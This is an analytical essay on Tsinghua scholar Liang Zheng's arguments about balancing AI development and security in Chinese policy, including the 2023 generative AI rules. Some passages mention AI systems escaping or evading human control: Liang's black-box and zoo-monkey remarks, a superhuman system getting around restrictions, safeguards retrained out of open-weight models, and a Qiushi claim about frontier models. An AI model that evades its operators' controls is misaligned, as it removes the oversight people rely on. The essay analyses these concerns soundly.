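# Liang Zheng on Balancing AI Development and Security in Chinese Policy

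## Who Liang Zheng is and what the policy terms mean

Liang Zheng (梁正; Liang is the surname) is a professor of public policy at Tsinghua University in Beijing who writes and speaks about how governments should regulate artificial intelligence. He believes that China can regulate AI for safety without giving up innovation or industrial strength, and that the industry does better with well-made rules than with none. He uses much of the vocabulary Chinese officials have developed for this question. Some of the terms have a definite place in law, while others are closer to slogans. The most important word, *anquan*, has no single English equivalent.

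### His posts and his influence

Liang Zheng is vice dean of Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG). I-AIIG's undated staff profile, *LIANG Zheng*, also lists him as a professor in the School of Public Policy and Management and deputy director of the China Institute for Science and Technology Policy, both at Tsinghua. The vice deanship is the best confirmed of the three posts because I-AIIG used the title in April 2026 in *Professor Liang Zheng Delivers Keynote Speech at Online Conference* (2026). Liang received his doctorate in economics from Nankai University in 2003. The profile gives his fields as innovation policy, the globalisation of research, intellectual property and standards, and the governance of new technologies. It lists no technical AI research.

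It is unclear whether Liang still holds a fourth post, as director of the university's research centre for AI governance. A page from his school in March 2024 and his byline in February 2025 both listed him as director, but the profile omits the post.

None of these posts gives Liang the power to issue or enforce rules. In China, ministries and regulators hold that power. For example, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator, issued the main rules for chatbots and image generators with the agreement of six other bodies, including the police ministry and the state planning commission. Liang's past work for the state was advisory. He contributed to the research behind a national science and technology plan, and sat on expert groups for the national innovation survey (2014–2017) and for an innovation dialogue with the United States (2015–2018).

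Advice can still matter a good deal. Singer, Elmgren and Guest (2025), in *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*, drew on dozens of interviews and described academics as "main conduits for policy ideas" in the Chinese system, often with direct access to senior leaders. Their examples are more senior than Liang. One is Xue Lan, the dean of I-AIIG, whom they call an important outside adviser to the State Council, China's cabinet. Xue also chairs the National Expert Committee on AI Governance, according to Pekingnology's *Xue Lan on AI Governance*. Some of Liang's influence probably comes through his dean and the institute, though that is an inference from the organisation chart. The state also influences academics. Singer and colleagues point out that university presidents are generally Communist Party officials, so that research priorities stay in line with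 national ones.

The rest of Liang's public role is commentary and dialogue. In *Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a survey of Chinese bodies comparable to the British and American AI safety institutes, Elmgren and Guest (2024) classed I-AIIG as a policy institute that does no technical testing of its own, and recommended it to foreign governments as a partner for international cooperation. The institute runs a yearly forum for Chinese and foreign experts, and its staff take part in "track II" talks, which are unofficial meetings between countries where no one can commit a government. Liang once belonged to a US–China research group on business and trade, according to Georgetown University's *Liang Zheng*. He also meets companies, and I-AIIG reported that he led a delegation to the robot maker Leju Robotics on 1 April 2026.

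Readers of Liang's articles need to distinguish his own views from those he reports. In Liang (2025), *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, which he wrote for the state newspaper China Daily, many of the key sentences begin with China, which "emphasizes", "stresses" or "is exploring" something. He is explaining the government's position to foreigners, with evident approval, so the article is weaker evidence of what he would argue himself than an interview in which he speaks for himself.

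### Development and security

The official formula is 发展和安全并重, "development and security, weighted equally". Development covers economic and technological growth, and security covers protection from harm. The last two characters, *bingzhong*, mean that neither goal ranks above the other. But the formula doesn't specify how much of one goal to give up for the other, so an official can't use it to decide whether fewer harmful outputs justify a three-month delay.

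Liang's interpretation of the balance leans somewhat toward development. China, he wrote, holds that "the failure to achieve development constitutes the greatest insecurity". He was defending aid to poorer countries that lack computing power and trained people, and the remark is reasonable enough in that context. Applied generally, it would make security a reason to build faster as well as a reason to hold back, so the two sides of the balance would no longer be independent of each other.

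The word for security in the formula is *anquan* (安全). English speakers usually separate safety, which concerns accidents and malfunctions, from security, which concerns enemies and attacks. Chinese uses *anquan* for both, and in AI policy it covers accidents, misuse, loss of human control, data protection, content control and state security.

Translators therefore have to choose each time, as they did with the speech Chinese President Xi Jinping gave at the opening of the World AI Conference in Shanghai on 17 July 2026. In the Chinese text, *习近平在2026世界人工智能大会暨人工智能全球治理高级别会议开幕式上的主旨讲话（全文）* (2026), Xi affirms the formula word for word, saying that China has always given equal weight to development and *anquan*. The official English version, Xi (2026), *Full text*, has China laying "great emphasis on safety and security in AI development", which translates *anquan* with two words and omits the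 equal weighting. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs used the same English phrase in *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). Elsewhere in the speech, *anquan* is translated as "security" alone, as when Xi objects to countries that overstretch the idea of national security. Anyone who reads only the English will take the passage to be about safety and miss that Xi was describing a balance.

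A measure can count as *anquan* without concerning accidents or runaway machines. China's rules on political content are the clearest case. The chatbot rules mentioned above, the Cyberspace Administration's *生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法* (Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, 2023), have been in force since 15 August 2023. Article 4 forbids output that incites subversion of state power, damages the country's image or undermines national unity, as well as terrorism, pornography and ethnic hatred. Article 17 requires an *anquan* assessment from any service with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation", regardless of whether the model could help someone build a weapon or escape its operator's control.

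The technical standard behind such checks is more detailed. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, a research group that studies Chinese media and political language, examined the version that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. It requires developers to guard against 31 "main safety and security risks", with violations of "core socialist values" listed first. Developers must also keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions and update it every month. One set of sample questions, which a body involved in drafting the standard helped to write, treats talk of Taiwan's democratisation as a threat to national unity. A chatbot that described Taiwan's elections accurately could fail such a test and be considered unsafe in the Chinese sense, even if it had not malfunctioned.

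Colville concludes that political control is China's first priority in AI safety. The order of the 31 listed risks is thin evidence for that by itself, and Colville grants that some of them match international ones. Elmgren and Guest describe a September 2024 risk framework from China's national cybersecurity standards committee that covers dangers Western researchers also worry about, including biological weapons and loss of human control. But they note that this framework was voluntary, whereas a company must satisfy the regulator on content before launching a public chatbot. That difference in legal force supports Colville's reading better than the ranking does, at least for the rules of 2024 and 2025.

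### Inclusive and prudent regulation

The central phrase in Chinese debates about how strictly to regulate is 包容审慎监管, "inclusive and prudent regulation". *Baorong* (包容) means to contain or to tolerate, and here it means that officials should tolerate new kinds of business that do not fit the existing rules. The usual translation, "inclusive", is slightly misleading, since the word does not refer here to including disadvantaged groups. *Shenshen* (审慎) means careful, and Chinese regulators also use it for the "prudential" supervision of banks. Officials are meant to be careful about both the risks of the new business and the risk of acting too early. *Jianguan* (监管) combines the characters for watching and managing, so the policy assumes supervision even when officials are tolerant.

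The principle is older than generative AI. Li Keqiang, then premier, used it in the Government Work Report of March 2017 as the basis for rules on emerging industries. A few months later the state planning commission and other ministries applied it to the sharing economy, such as ride-hailing and shared bicycles. In August 2019 the General Office of the State Council extended it to online platforms in guiding opinions that set out what officials should do. They should write suitable rules for new businesses that they understand and that are growing well, and stop forcing old rules onto them. They should allow an observation period for businesses they cannot yet judge and avoid stifling them at the start. They should strictly regulate businesses that could do serious damage and close illegal ones.

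That October, the State Council put the principle into a binding regulation. Article 55 of the Regulation on Optimizing the Business Environment, in force since January 2020, requires government departments to leave new technologies and business models enough room to grow while ensuring quality and safety. Departments may not simply ban them or leave them unregulated.

That second prohibition separates the principle from light-touch regulation, which means few and mild rules in all cases. Inclusive and prudent regulation allows very heavy intervention once officials see serious harm. The principle had been in force for more than a year when the market regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan in April 2021 for abusing its dominant position. For AI, strict rules came early. The content prohibitions in Article 4 apply in full to companies of every size from their first day of public service.

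Liang and others call a limit of that kind a red line, which developers may not cross whatever the commercial benefit. The opposite worry is over-regulation, meaning rules whose harm to innovation outweighs the harm they prevent. Officials who invoke the principle promise to maintain the red lines and avoid over-regulation, without the principle defining where the red lines should be.

Two other terms often appear with it. Under tiered and classified regulation (分类分级监管), regulators sort services by type, grade them by risk, and set obligations to match. Article 17 of the Interim Measures is a simple example, because it requires the extra assessment and algorithm filing only from services that can influence or mobilise the public. A tiered system can be lenient or harsh, depending on what officials put in each tier. Under agile governance (敏捷治理), officials make rules in small steps and revise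 them as the technology changes. The word "interim" in the title of the 2023 rules fits this approach. Liang describes a "flexible governance model" in which government, scientists and industry manage risks together, and Tsinghua's Chinese summary of the article calls this agile governance.

Article 3 of the Interim Measures uses most of these terms in a single sentence, but does not mention agile governance. Under the article, quoted here in translation, the state upholds the principles of "giving equal weight to development and security" and of "combining the promotion of innovation with governance according to law". It also takes "effective measures to encourage the innovative development of generative AI" and applies "inclusive and prudent, tiered and classified regulation" to generative AI services.

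Article 3 encourages generative AI itself but regulates generative AI *services*. Article 2 accordingly exempts companies and laboratories that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in mainland China. Article 3 is otherwise a statement of principle that defines none of its terms, and Article 16 leaves the relevant departments to write the tiered rules later. The equal weighting of development and security was new in the final text; Singer and colleagues contrast it with a more restrictive draft.

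### Xi Jinping's speech of July 2026

Three years later, the official line still paired development with security but said more about security. Xi offered the Shanghai conference four "observations", on openness and innovation, control of risk, respect for different civilisations, and a larger role for the United Nations and developing countries in governing AI. On risk, Xi called for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI "is always under human control". When discussing China's own record, Xi promised AI that is "safe, secure and controllable" and compared it to a fine horse that should gallop "with both speed and stability". A warning near the end is sharper in Chinese than in English. In the Chinese text, Xi says that the faster the technology advances, the more precisely governments must judge how much to regulate, and the more promptly they must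 improve their measures against loss of control.

The phrase "inclusive and prudent regulation" does not appear in the speech, but little should be read into that, since Xi was addressing foreign leaders and the phrase belongs to domestic administration. Wei, Zhou and colleagues (2026), *携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系述评之二*, a commentary for the state news agency Xinhua, quotes the conference chair's statement, which lists the related terms "agile governance" and "tiered management" side by side as separate items. A month later the People's Daily, the party's newspaper, published Wei Liang (2026), *为携手构建公正合理的全球人工智能治理体系贡献中国方案*, which repeats the equal-weight formula and describes a system of supervision that adapts over time and sorts AI by type and risk.

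Liang's language is hard to distinguish from the state's. In April 2026, three months before the speech, he told an online conference that AI governance "requires a dynamic balance between development and risk prevention", as I-AIIG reported. The similarity doesn't show who borrowed from whom, because both men were drawing on a formula that had been in Article 3 since 2023. The Xinhua writers come even closer to Liang's own thesis. Wei and colleagues argue that making AI trustworthy doesn't shackle its development but helps it develop in a healthy and orderly way. Liang had told the state broadcaster CGTN much the same in *中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践* (2024), and had given the reason that the industry's own development would be riskier without a red line. Unlike a call for balance, that is a causal claim that could turn out to be false.

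## His argument that safety rules help the AI industry

Liang made his causal claim most fully in March 2024, in a six-minute interview with CGTN. Guo (2024), in *Tech Talk*, wrote it up as a string of short quotations and paraphrases. Liang's school reposted the text as *中国在人工智能监管领域的探索与实践*, so he presumably had no quarrel with the wording. The remarks come in fragments, but they fit together as an argument:

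1. AI companies complain that they are already developing slowly, and that norms will slow them further.
2. Without a red line, the industry's own development would be at greater risk.
3. Large models are black boxes. Nobody can explain scientifically how their abilities emerge, so they may act against human beings.
4. People cannot reason with an intelligence so different from their own. They can only confine it or impose restrictions on it.
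5. Some limits must therefore be compulsory, and the industry is better off with them.

Liang himself argues from the black box to compulsory limits. Guo (2024), in the text for a companion clip in *Expert*, summarises him as saying that a model may act against people and that "therefore" there must be some restrictions. The black box gives the public a reason to want limits, but it doesn't explain why companies would gain from them. To show that they would, Liang needs to assume that a serious AI accident would cost companies more than the limits do, but he never states this assumption.

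The claim was already circulating in China. Nine months earlier, *Avoiding Catastrophic Risks for Healthy Development of AI* (2023) defended the international open letters about AI danger on the same grounds, arguing that controlling the risks would keep development "steady and healthy". The claim is reassuring to an industry, but whether it is true depends on the industry's situation.

### When a limit helps the companies it binds

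Liang does not deny that rules take up companies' time. He answered their complaint by saying "You must find a better way to solve the risks", then asserted that standards help the industry develop better.

A simple example shows how he could be right. Suppose ten AI companies each decide whether to run a safety test that costs 10 million yuan a year. Each company that skips the test adds two percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, which would frighten customers away from all ten and cost each of them 100 million yuan. Testing would save a company an expected 2 million yuan a year but cost it 10 million, so all ten skip the test, and each faces an expected loss of 20 million a year. If the government requires the test, each company pays 10 million to avoid that loss and comes out an expected 10 million ahead.

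The result depends heavily on the figures. A small company that would lose only 30 million yuan in a disaster avoids an expected loss of 6 million but pays 10 million for the test, so the rule leaves it worse off even though the industry as a whole gains. If each test lowers the chance of disaster by half a percentage point instead of two, the original ten companies each avoid an expected loss of 5 million and pay 10 million, so the rule leaves them all worse off. The benefit also disappears if a foreign competitor that does not have to test takes more than 10 million yuan of profit a year from each Chinese company.

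Liang gives no figures of this kind, so he shows that some rules can help an industry but not which ones. His argument is strongest for a few limits on very large harms, which is what "red line" suggests, and much weaker for the rules Guo lists at the end of the article, such as labels on machine-generated pictures and protection of portrait rights. Those may be good rules, but they have little to do with the black box. Liang has also spoken about over-regulation and a possible AI law, but the 2024 interview contains no test for telling a useful limit from an excessive one.

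His remark about the industry's risk could also refer to the risk of a ban. A company that doesn't know where the limit is may spend a year on a product and then see officials ban it. A published red line reduces that risk, even if no accident ever happens. This would be a good argument in China, where regulators can intervene abruptly, but Liang does not make it in the interview.

The industry's growth since then is weak evidence for his argument. Companies had filed 748 generative AI services under the Interim Measures' filing requirement by the end of 2025, 446 of them that year, according to chinapolicy, a newsletter on Chinese policy. Compulsory filing did not stop companies from entering the market. But demand for AI was also rising quickly, and nobody knows how many services would have appeared, or how much sooner, without the requirement.

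### The black box and the monkey

Engineers can read every number inside a large model, but they usually can't trace how those numbers produce a particular answer. As models grow, they also gain some abilities that no one set out to build, which researchers call emergent. Liang says science cannot yet explain these abilities, so he speaks of an "uncontrollable risk".

However, people can control things they cannot explain. Doctors used general anaesthetics safely for well over a century without an agreed theory of how they work, because they could control the dose and watch the patient. Some AI controls, such as watermarks and kill switches, also work without anyone understanding the model's reasoning. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* lists both among the technical measures in version 2.0 of China's voluntary risk framework,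 which a standards body released in September 2025. Liang's worry is still partly justified, because doctors have seen millions of patients react to the same few drugs, whereas each new model may have abilities that its developers did not think to test for.

Liang then asks how anyone could tell a different kind of intelligence what is good for people. "It's like talking to a monkey about what it should do," he told CGTN. Since communication fails, he said, "you can only put it in the zoo or make some restrictions compulsorily."

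AI researchers pursue two broad strategies for making a powerful system safe. One is alignment, which means training the system to pursue what people want. The other is control, which means setting limits meant to hold even if the system's aims are bad, such as restricted network access or an off switch. Taken literally, Liang's comparison implies relying on control alone.

The comparison between AI and a zoo monkey is too pessimistic about whether AI can be taught. Language models follow instructions in ordinary language, and developers often change their behaviour through training. The results are unreliable, but much better than anyone gets by talking to a monkey. The comparison is also too optimistic about containment. A zoo works because the keepers are cleverer than the animals. If an AI system became cleverer than its operators, which is the case people most fear, it might find a way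 around the restrictions.

A legal red line also differs from a cage because it binds the developer, whereas a cage holds the animal directly. A company can obey a rule against losing control of its model only if its engineers know how to keep control, and a government can't create that knowledge by making the rule compulsory. Liang's argument therefore supports funding safety research, or forbidding the release of models that nobody can restrain, at least as well as it supports writing general duties into law. He may not have meant the comparison to be taken this far, since he was improvising on television.

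His concern has since gained acceptance in the party's own publications. In November 2026, Qing Yuan wrote in *Qiushi*, the party's theoretical journal, that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraint and might develop goals that people did not intend (*如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*). The article gives no examples, so it is better evidence of officials' worries than of the models' behavior.

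### Open source and the cage

By his April 2026 keynote on a "dynamic balance", Liang was describing a system of rules more than a single red line. I-AIIG reported him as saying that China's approach had become more "institutionalized, scenario-based, and systematic", with data security, algorithm regulation and ethical standards as its parts. A balance is a vaguer standard than a red line that a company can break, because almost any policy can count as balanced.

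In the discussion that followed, Liang talked about open-source models, whose developers publish the weights (the numbers that training produces) so that anyone can download, run and change the models. He said open development promotes inclusive innovation and global collaboration but "requires stronger governance capacities".

Open models are the hardest case for Liang's zoo analogy. Once people have copied a model's weights, its developer cannot recall or switch off the copies, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A red line for open models would have to apply before release, because afterwards regulators have no single company to restrain. The I-AIIG report does not say whether Liang would accept that, or whose capacities he wants to strengthen.

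China has a lot at stake in open models. *从这些妙喻读懂人工智能时代之问的中国答案* (2026), a commentary from the state broadcaster CCTV, claims that China has eight of the world's ten leading open models and more than ten billion downloads. Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing signals tiered governance of open weight models* describes open release as a partial answer to American controls on advanced chips, because developers around the world help improve Chinese models faster than China could with its own limited hardware. According to CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model up to then, in July 2026.

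The same month, Trivium China (2026), a policy consultancy, noted growing speculation that safety concerns would lead regulators to stop such releases, and read Xi's Shanghai speech as a commitment to continue them. Tang Jie, the founder of the AI company Zhipu, went further in an internal memo, arguing that real safety comes from broad participation and oversight, not technological barriers, according to The Next Web's *Zhipu’s founder says frontier AI should stay open to everyone*. That may hold for flaws that outsiders can find and repair, but it is less convincing for a model that could help someone build a weapon, because one malicious user is enough. Liang's position lies somewhere between a ban and Tang's confidence in openness, but he hasn't said when he would refuse a release.

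### Demand and public money

Liang also proposes ways to help the industry besides good rules. On 5 March 2026, commenting on how China should build an "intelligent economy", he proposed open application scenarios, innovative policies and moderate subsidies. He wanted these to bring supply and demand together by making AI cheaper to use and easier for the market to accept. GMT8 Press' *Tsinghua University's Liang Zheng* (2026) carried the comment as a one-sentence news flash, which misprints his name as "Li Zheng" in the text.

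An application scenario is a real setting, such as a production line, a hospital or a stretch of road, where companies can use AI. "Opening" a scenario means letting outside developers into it. *以场景应用为牵引 拓展丰富智能经济新形态* (2026), an article in the state-run Economic Information Daily, explains how this would work for difficult products such as chips and industrial software. Leading manufacturers would share their operating conditions and anonymised data with research institutes and smaller companies, which would then test and improve their products under real working conditions. The developers would get a first customer, and later customers would take less risk.

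Liang was supporting government policy here. Premier Li Qiang delivered the annual government work report on the same day, and Xinhua's *China's AI push shaping a burgeoning 'smart economy'* (2026) noted that the report called for new forms of the smart economy for the first time. The text printed in the National Bureau of Statistics' newspaper (2026) encourages state-owned companies to take the lead in opening scenarios and promises more support for small and medium-sized companies that adopt digital technology. Liang had already emphasized use the previous September, when he said in an interview, China Daily's *AI+ initiative a blueprint for international cooperation* (2025), that past industrial revolutions succeeded through the wide adoption of new technologies, not just invention.

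So Liang would promote the industry by creating customers and spending public money, as well as by making rules that suit it. This complicates his earlier claim, because if Chinese AI companies prosper while the state finds them customers and subsidises their products, it would be hard to tell whether the red lines helped.

Public support gives Liang a partial answer about small companies. In *让智能经济更好惠及民生* (2026), Zheng Xiawu, an AI researcher at Xiamen University, observes that small businesses adopting AI often lack money, skilled staff and the capacity to maintain their systems, and recommends shared services that spread the cost. A public testing centre could similarly spread the cost of testing for small developers that have to prove their models safe. In the example of the ten companies, a subsidy of 5 million yuan towards the test would turn the small company's loss of 4 million into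 a gain of 1 million. Liang has not proposed such support. The subsidies he mentioned were for the cost of using AI, and he did not say how large a "moderate" subsidy would be.

Scenarios can also be a way to regulate. The Economic Information Daily article recommends regulatory sandboxes, in which officials let companies try something new within set limits. For example, self-driving cars may operate in real traffic only in certain zones and at certain hours. The company gets to test its cars in the market, while officials limit the harm a mistake can do. Among the policies close to Liang's proposals, sandboxes come closest to combining development and security in a single measure.

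### Exclusion and arms control

The objection about foreign competitors remains. Fudan Development Institute's *AI Governance Pursues Balanced Development and Security* describes the United States as promoting AI through deregulation while protecting its lead with export controls. A Chinese company competing with American ones could lose business because of a domestic red line and also lose access to chips.

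The best reply that Liang's statements support is to make the red line international. In the 2024 interview he recalled that governments agreed on some nuclear arms control during the Cold War and asked, "why can't we do the same with possible threats of AI?" If every country accepted the same limit, none would lose business by respecting it. He does not address what happens if other countries refuse. His closest remark is that China regards a failure to develop as "the greatest insecurity", which is, if anything, a reason to loosen the limit.

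Liang objects to how Western governments invoke security. He told CGTN that the United States and some Western countries exclude others from AI development "in the name of so-called security and value", and warned that international governance could fragment. In *China shaping AI governance mechanism*, Liang (2025) complained of "exclusive circles" driven by ideology and warned that AI could outpace regulation, with "catastrophic consequences". His complaint about exclusion doesn't apply to every forum, since China took part in the British AI safety summit of November 2023 and signed its declaration.

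The two positions are compatible if countries share the technology and jointly forbid certain uses of it. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), by the American AI safety research institute MIRI, cites the November 2024 agreement on AI and nuclear weapons between Xi and then US president Joe Biden as a precedent. The two leaders affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and neither had to restrict anyone's access to chips or AI models to do so.

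But nuclear arms control also involved a great deal of exclusion. The Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 let some states keep nuclear weapons while others promised not to acquire them, and suppliers restricted the sale of sensitive equipment. China did not join the treaty until 1992. An American official could cite the same history to defend export controls.

Liang's own view of the technology adds to the difficulty. In the September 2025 interview he said that AI, and advanced generative models in particular, "should remain a shared resource". If such a model is also a black box that may act against human beings, sharing it spreads the danger, even if governments have agreed to forbid certain uses. He would need to explain which models are safe to share, who decides, and how to tell a genuine security reason from a "so-called" one, but he has not done so in his statements so far.

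Diplomacy has moved a little closer to his position. In May 2026 the Chinese and American leaders agreed to launch an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to CISS, Tsinghua's centre for international security. In July, 29 countries signed the founding agreement of the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, days after the first United Nations dialogue on AI governance in Geneva, as China Economic Net's *Can China's AI governance experience travel?* (2026) reported. But Liang sounds less hopeful than he did in 2024. According to a news item on I-AIIG's home page, he said that governance is falling behind the technology, the gaps in capability between countries are widening, and a broader consensus is difficult to build.

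## Inclusive and prudent regulation tested on China's AI rules

In his interviews and newspaper articles, Liang has said very little about over-regulation. His most direct comment on the Interim Measures, the 2023 rules for chatbots and image generators, came two weeks after they took effect. In *Providing China's Solution to Generative AI Governance*, Gong (2023) reported his view that the rules reflected a change in governance, with regulators adopting "a more flexible method" for a technology whose effects they could not predict. Liang approved of the rules in general but discussed no specific provision. The same article calls China's approach "inclusive and prudential", but that was the view of another scholar, Yin Ximing of the Beijing Institute of Technology.

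Liang doesn't complain that rules slow AI companies down either; he was answering that complaint in his CGTN interview. In his February 2025 China Daily article, he seems more worried about rules that come too late, writing that existing governance structures "can no longer keep pace" and asking for "proactive frameworks". That article is about international governance, though, so it doesn't settle what he thinks of rules at home.

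### The institute's report with Alibaba

I-AIIG has warned of over-regulation much more plainly in *全球人工智能治理与中国方案* (Global AI Governance and the Chinese Approach), a draft report for public comment that it wrote with the technology company Alibaba. Gu, Liu and colleagues (2024) argue that excitement about a new technology leads people to mistake possible risks for present ones, and that officials then regulate too much and too early, which discourages investment. They advise patience, along with a flexible framework for the newest systems, whose risks nobody understands well yet. They conclude that "not developing is the greatest insecurity and the greatest risk".

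Alibaba, which employed two of the four authors, had an obvious interest in that conclusion because it develops the Qwen models and rents out the computing power that other AI companies need. The report includes a box praising Alibaba's models. It also claims that only the people who build and use AI can directly perceive its risks, which would leave regulators dependent on companies like Alibaba to learn about them. Liang was one of two reviewers. He presumably had no strong objection to the text, but he may not have shared every opinion in it. The line about insecurity reappears in his China Daily article about seven months later, where he attributes it to China.

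The report's evidence from Europe is weak. The authors say that France and Germany got the European Union to soften its AI Act, a law that grades AI systems by risk, late in the negotiations. As evidence of the benefit, they cite the 23 good open-source models that the EU produced in 2023, against China's 15. But the negotiators only reached their deal in December 2023, so a late concession can hardly explain models released that year.

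### What changed between April and July 2023

The Interim Measures are a better test because the Cyberspace Administration published a draft, then changed it substantially. It released the draft on 11 April 2023 and took comments until 10 May, according to the law firm Zhong Lun's *要点解析* (2023). The final text appeared on 13 July. Han Kun Law Offices (2023) marked every difference between the two versions in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》与征求意见稿对比*. Five differences matter most here.

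| Subject | Draft, April 2023 | Final text, July 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Developing or using generative AI products to serve the mainland public | Services to the mainland public; research and internal use expressly excluded |
| Accuracy | Output must be true and accurate; providers must guarantee that training data are too | Providers must take effective measures to make output and data more accurate |
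| Correcting a model | Within three months, prevent the model from producing the offending content again | Promptly stop and remove illegal content, correct the model, and report to the authorities |
| Penalties where no other law applies | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases, suspension or termination of the service and a fine of 10,000 to 100,000 yuan | Warnings and orders to correct; in serious cases, suspension |
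| Security assessment | Every service, before it opens to the public | Only services with "public opinion attributes or the capacity for social mobilisation" |

The exclusion of research and internal use spared companies the most work. In *平衡与发展*, Duan, Cai and Jin (2023), lawyers at Han Kun, write that it greatly lightened the burden on companies still developing a model and reassured those that wanted AI only for their own staff. A bank could give its employees a chatbot for drafting memos without following rules meant for public services. The draft had also referred to serving the public, so the final text partly just clarified which uses the rules covered.

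The public lost a pre-release check on models under these rules. This is awkward for Liang's argument because a black box that "may act against human beings" could do so in the laboratory or in a company whose computers it runs. Laws on personal data and network security still apply in both places, but legislators did not write them with that danger in mind.

The change on accuracy is easier to defend. Chatbots make confident false statements, so under the draft nearly every provider would have broken the rules on its first day. The final text instead requires providers to take effective measures to make answers accurate. Suppose a chatbot tells someone to take double the safe dose of a medicine. Under the draft, the false answer alone would have been a breach. Under the final rules, an official who relies on the accuracy duty must consider whether the provider took effective measures, and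 a provider with a decent testing programme may well have done so. This weakens the injured user's case, but a standard that nobody could meet would probably have led to selective enforcement rather than accurate chatbots.

The three-month deadline had a similar problem. Retraining a model makes a bad answer less likely but can't guarantee that no user will ever get it again. Dropping the deadline freed companies from a requirement they might not have been able to meet, but it also left users without a date after which they could say that a company had failed. The final text did, however, add a duty for companies to report illegal content to the authorities.

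PwC (2023) notes in *《生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法》正式落地* that the final text removed the draft's fines and the power to terminate a service. The fines were too small to matter to a large company, but termination was a serious threat. Without it, officials can only suspend a provider that repeatedly breaches a duty that no other Chinese law imposes. Penalties are still heavy for breaches that other laws cover. The Personal Information Protection Law, for example, allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5 percent of a year's turnover.

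The fifth change exempted the makers of narrow tools, such as a program that writes product descriptions, from a security assessment before launch. The final rules select services for this assessment by their influence on public opinion, so the public lost an advance check on services that could hurt people in other ways. For example, a program that advises farmers on mixing pesticides has little capacity for social mobilisation, but wrong advice from it might poison somebody.

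Companies offering general chatbots still had to undergo the assessment and file their algorithms. Yin told Science and Technology Daily that China had chosen a registration system, under which regulators do not restrict innovation as long as companies respect trust and safety. The process is stricter than "registration" suggests, because a company has to satisfy the regulator about its chatbot's content before launch.

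### Lenient about errors, strict about politics

Fujio Kawashima (2025) of Kobe University, in *中国生成AI規制における「規制と技術革新」の均衡点*, describes a sharp turn between the April draft and the July final text. Kawashima sees the draft as a pre-emptive move with a strong element of control that extended back to model development, and the final text as much more considerate of innovation. Jia and Wang (2023), in *China's new regulation over Generative AI is less stringent than previously known*, had already called the rules "much-more-supportive-than-expected" on the day they came out, and noted that Premier Li Qiang had publicly encouraged the big technology companies the day before. Officials wanted investment and growth that summer, which may explain the changes at least as well as any regulatory principle.

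But while the final text reduced the duties about accuracy, it expanded the list of political offences. Article 4 kept the draft's bans on content such as incitement to separatism and promotion of terrorism, and added bans on content that endangers national security and interests or damages the country's image. The final text also requires the Cyberspace Administration to arrange technical measures against foreign services that break the rules, which in practice means blocking them. Some content rules did loosen slightly. The final text forbids "false and harmful" information, where the draft had forbidden all false information, and it drops a vague ban on anything that might disturb economic or social order.

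This fits the reading of Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, better than Kawashima's. The University of Cologne's *A new paper by Angela Huyue Zhang* reports that she describes a two-track approach, "strict information control juxtaposed with industry-friendly regulation". She attributes it to an authoritarian government's need for new technology for growth and surveillance, and its fear that citizens will use that technology to organise. On this view, regulators are helping the companies, and people who consider China the world's strictest AI regulator have looked only at its information control. The China Project's *China sets restrictions on generative AI, but leaves room for innovation* puts more emphasis on control. It calls control the rules' primary purpose and treats the room for development as a concession.

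Ling and Ma (2025), in *家长式防控、守夜人看护与伴侣型监管*, offer a friendlier description. They compare the EU to a controlling parent, the United States to a night watchman, and China and Britain to a partner who regulates alongside the companies. The partner comparison fits China's treatment of research and accuracy fairly well, but it fits political content badly because companies cannot negotiate those rules.

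So "inclusive" and "prudent" largely apply to different risks. Officials tolerate immature technology and honest mistakes but are strict about speech that might threaten the party's authority. The two approaches overlap in places, because developers have to filter training data and test answers on political subjects. This costs small companies proportionally more than large ones, so strict control of information also hinders innovation.

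Neither track does much about the danger that Liang stresses. The Interim Measures do not specifically require tests of whether a model could help build a biological weapon or escape its operator's control, and the risk framework that covers those dangers is voluntary.

### When should a regulator act?

A principle that guided officials would have ruled out at least one of the two 2023 texts, but inclusive and prudent regulation could be used to defend both. It had been binding on government departments since January 2020, so it applied to the April draft as well as the July rules, even though only the July rules mention it. The draft could be defended on the grounds that an unfamiliar technology called for prudence, and the final rules on the grounds that a young industry needed room.

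The State Council's 2019 guidance looks more helpful, because under it officials should observe a business they cannot yet judge and strictly regulate one that could do serious damage. Generative AI falls into both groups. If, as Liang says, nobody can explain how a model's abilities emerge, officials cannot yet judge it and should wait, but they should step in if it may also act against human beings. Liang favors stepping in, but he bases this on his fear of the harm rather than on the principle.

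In *Progressive AI regulation*, Zhang Linghan (2026), a professor at the China University of Political Science and Law, proposes a clearer rule, arguing that Chinese regulators respond to "concrete and observable risks, rather than hypothetical future scenarios". Her examples run from the 2022 rules on recommendation algorithms, which followed complaints about manipulation and unfair competition, to the 2026 rules on AI companions, which address emotional dependence. She says the 2023 rules focus on services and the security of their content, leaving room to develop the underlying models.

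Her description doesn't fit the 2023 case very well. Alibaba presented its chatbot Tongyi Qianwen on the same day the Cyberspace Administration published its draft, and hardly any Chinese services were open to the general public by then, so the regulator was acting on what it expected chatbots to say. Chinese officials seem willing to act on hypothetical harm when the harm is political.

Liang's rule works as advice for damage that people can see and repair. If fraudsters begin to imitate relatives' voices, officials can count the cases, require labels and tighten the requirement a year later if it fails. The rule works much less well for the release of a model's weights, where a mistake is permanent, or for a weapon that needs to work only once. For those, a regulator would have to decide in advance what test result should stop a release, and neither Liang nor the principle of "inclusive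 and prudent" regulation specifies one.

### Should China pass one AI law?

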